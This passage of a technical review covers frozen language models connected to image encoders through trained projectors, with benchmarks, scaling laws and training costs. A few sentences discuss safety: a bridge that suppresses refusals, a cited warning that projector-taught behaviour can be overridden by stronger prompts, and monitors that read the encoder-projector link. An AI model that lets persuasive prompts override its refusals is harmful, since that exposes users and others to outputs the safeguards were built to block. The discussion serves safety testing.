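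In the paper's comparison with older frozen systems, BLIP-2 scored 34.0% on MMMU, the easier version of MMMU-Pro, and GLM-5.2 with its projector scored 71.4%. But GLM-5.2 scored 63.6% on MMMU without seeing any images, so most of that progress could come from a more knowledgeable language model rather than better vision.

The researchers trained projectors for four smaller Qwen3 models with identical data and settings. On MMMU-Pro, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 31.9%, the 8 billion model 41.3%, the 14 billion model 45.3% and the 32 billion model 43.4%. Their scores without images hardly changed with size, so larger models were better at using the images, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The study's two largest models, both bigger than these four, scored about 12 points higher, but their training also differed.

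The researchers conclude that even larger language models would not help much, because GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMMU-Pro. Their other results make this doubtful. Nemotron did clearly better than GLM-5.2 on BLINK, and the newer GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with the same projector recipe and slightly different test settings.

On questions with more than one image, GLM-5.2 scored only 1.8 points higher with the images than without them. With the images, it gave no answer that the scoring program could read in 44.5% of cases, compared with 1.7% without them. The projector was trained only on single images, so the failure may come from its training data rather than from freezing.

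Further training of the projector supports that explanation. The researchers trained it on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time and joined the pictures for each question into a single image. Accuracy at finding the same point in two pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, and accuracy at matching art styles rose from 53.8% to 76.9%. Counting improved less, from 40.0% to 45.8%. Performance on the other tasks stayed about the same or improved. Each result comes from a single run, but they show that the system could learn much of what it lacked without changing the language model.

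**Reasoning.** As a side effect of its first round of training, the projector also learned to make the frozen models skip reasoning, even when the researchers had switched it on. The example conversations in that round left the space for reasoning empty and went straight to the answer. On MMMU-Pro, only 19% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses contained any reasoning, compared with 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

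The researchers restored reasoning with reinforcement learning, again training only the projector. They used pictures of mathematics problems and rewarded the models for reasoning first and answering correctly. This raised MMMU-Pro scores by 5.4 and 5.7 points for the two smallest Qwen3 models but made little difference to the two larger ones, which had kept more of their reasoning. A bridge trained on ordinary data can therefore suppress reasoning in a frozen model, much as the latent links suppressed refusals, and retraining the bridge can restore it.

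Such retraining probably offers only limited guarantees. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* warns that behaviour taught through a projector acts like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger prompt can override it. If that is right, a developer who repairs a system's refusals by retraining the bridge should test the repair against users who try to talk the system out of refusing.

### Early and late fusion

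Researchers fit *scaling laws* to find out whether joint training matters more or less as models grow, which small experiments can't show. These formulas predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Researchers have recently fitted several to compare *early fusion* with *late fusion*, but papers use these terms in two different ways.

In Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, the terms describe where images and text meet inside the network. In early fusion, image patches go almost directly into the main transformer. In late fusion, they pass through a separate image encoder first. The researchers trained 457 models from scratch and found that the average loss $L$ fell with training computation $C$ at almost the same rate in both designs:

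$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11% for both early and late fusion. The best size for the main transformer grew with computation $C$ as $C^{0.526}$ for early fusion and $C^{0.636}$ for late fusion. Ten times the computation therefore makes the best size 3.4 times as large for early fusion and 4.3 times as large for late fusion. That difference is uncertain, because the size exponent had a standard deviation of about 0.09 when the researchers refitted their law to resampled data. Early-fusion models trained faster and needed less memory.

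*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses "early fusion" and "late fusion" to describe when images enter training. Early fusion mixes images and text from the first step, while late fusion trains a language model on text before images are added. All the models in the paper have a pretrained image encoder.

In their law, the loss includes a term for the shift that occurs once image captions enter the training:

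$$\Delta L = \pm\, B_0\, N^{-\gamma}\, \rho(R)\, \Phi(D), \qquad \rho(R) = \frac{kR}{kR + 1 - R}$$

$N$ is the size of the model, $R$ is the share of captions in the data after that point, and $\Phi$ grows from 0 towards 1 as the model trains on more of this data, $D$. The constants $B_0$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the law to experiments. The sign is negative for captions, which the model gets better at predicting, and positive for ordinary text, which it gets worse at predicting. When the total amount of data is fixed, late fusion concentrates the captions in a shorter period, which raises $R$ and makes both effects larger.

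The fitted $\gamma$ is 0.5 for captions and practically zero for text. Making the model four times as large therefore halves late fusion's advantage on captions and leaves its penalty on text unchanged. The measured advantage shrank from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion, close to what the law predicts. The advantage on captions also didn't consistently improve answers to questions about images, so Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion.

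The penalty on text was severe only when the later training contained no ordinary text. Without it, the larger model scored 31.4% on HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, compared with 48.6% for early fusion. With 22% ordinary text in the training mix, it scored 45.7%.

Neither study measures how much freezing reduces performance. Shukor and colleagues train all parts of their late-fusion models together from the start, and Liew and colleagues keep updating the language model after introducing images. Freezing the language model prevents such updates from making it worse at text, but also prevents it from learning to predict captions better by changing its weights. The scaling laws are better evidence of what developers will choose if they are free to train everything than of how freezing affects performance.

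*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, found that models that were first given images late in training tended to rely on what they had learned from language, an effect it calls "vision laziness". A frozen language model might be especially prone to this because it never trains on images, but the late-trained models in that study were not frozen.

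### What freezing saves

Freezing greatly reduces the memory that training needs. AdamW, the optimiser used for the projectors, stores two extra numbers for every parameter it trains. At four bytes each, that comes to 0.4 gigabytes for a projector with 50 million parameters and about 5.9 terabytes for all of GLM-5.2. Freezing saves less computation per example. Gradients still pass back through the whole language model, so freezing only avoids calculating updates for its weights, which is roughly a third of the work.

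A projector also needs little data. The one for GLM-5.2 was trained on about 131,000 conversations, then with reinforcement learning on problems drawn from a set of about 16,000. The experiments reported in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* covered seven language models and took about 5,900 GPU-hours in total, not counting preliminary and failed runs. The total is this low only because other companies had already trained the language models.

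With the Qwen3 models, the training loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps, and in some runs for more than a thousand, before it fell sharply. A developer who stopped training too early could wrongly conclude that a frozen model could not use images well.

The finished system takes about the same amount of computation to run whether or not its parts were frozen during training. Removing the encoder could change that amount, but studies disagree about whether it would rise or fall. Shukor and colleagues found that systems without a separate encoder work best with a smaller main transformer. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that such systems need a larger one, which uses about 1.25 times as much computation per token to reach the same loss on images. One likely reason is that the encoders in the second study were already pretrained,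 which left less work for the transformer.

Freezing also preserves the language model's existing ability with text, which training on images can weaken. *LinguDistill* (2026) restored this ability in one image-trained model by training it to imitate a frozen, text-only teacher on selected examples. The model's HellaSwag score rose to 39.4%, about a fifth higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

But training on images can also make a model better at working with text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model had to retrieve information from text under conditions it had not met in training. Its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 69.5% after further training that included images. Freezing a model prevents such gains as well as the losses.

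Frozen parts are easier to replace and therefore easier to compare. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) tested several image encoders by connecting each to a frozen language model through a small trained bridge. The same encoder performed best with two different language models. Because the language models stayed fixed, the researchers could attribute the differences to the encoders and their bridges.

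A bridge does not simply carry over to a new language model, however. To get a starting point for GLM-5.2, the researchers took the projector that Kimi K2.6 used with the same encoder. They looked for a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ that translate Kimi's embedding of each shared token $t$ into the new model's embedding, by minimising

$$\sum_t \lVert W e_t^{\text{Kimi}} + c - e_t^{\text{new}} \rVert^2$$

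This takes minutes on one GPU. For the Qwen3 models, the best translation still left an error of 77% to 89% of the squared size of the new embeddings, so most of the learning had to come from later training. Replacing a language model therefore means training a new bridge and repeating the safety tests.

Freezing the text model while adding image support also lets a company keep using the search vectors it has stored for millions of documents. *EmbeddingGemma 2* notes that software can translate old vectors into a new model's format, which makes this advantage less important.

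### How developers build current models

Developers who can afford joint training increasingly choose it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Google's Gemini as models trained on images from the start, and Llama 3 and Qwen3-VL as models whose developers added images to a finished language model. Liew and colleagues add Mistral Large 4, released in autumn 2026, to the first group. Neither list covers the current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding images later doesn't imply that the language model was frozen, because developers usually continue to train it.

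Frozen systems are still useful as a quick way to add vision to large text-only models such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For a company planning a new model from the start, the savings matter less, and the loss in fine-grained recognition counts against freezing.

Joint training doesn't necessarily remove the bridge, since a jointly trained model can still have an image encoder and a projector. A monitor could still read what passes between them, although the monitor would need checking after each round of training.

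Some developers may go further and remove the encoder. Chen and colleagues compared models with a pretrained encoder to models that receive image patches through one simple projection. At the largest scale for which they fitted their scaling law, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to predict text about images equally well. The gap narrowed with scale, and the fitted law predicts that it closes at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, well beyond the scale of the models they trained. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 1,600 times that many operations. The gap closes at a much larger scale for captioning and for reading text in pictures than for science and mathematics questions.

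If the prediction holds, large developers will have little reason to keep a separate encoder for most tasks. The picture itself would then be the only thing left to monitor at the language model's input, because the model would do all the interpreting internally.
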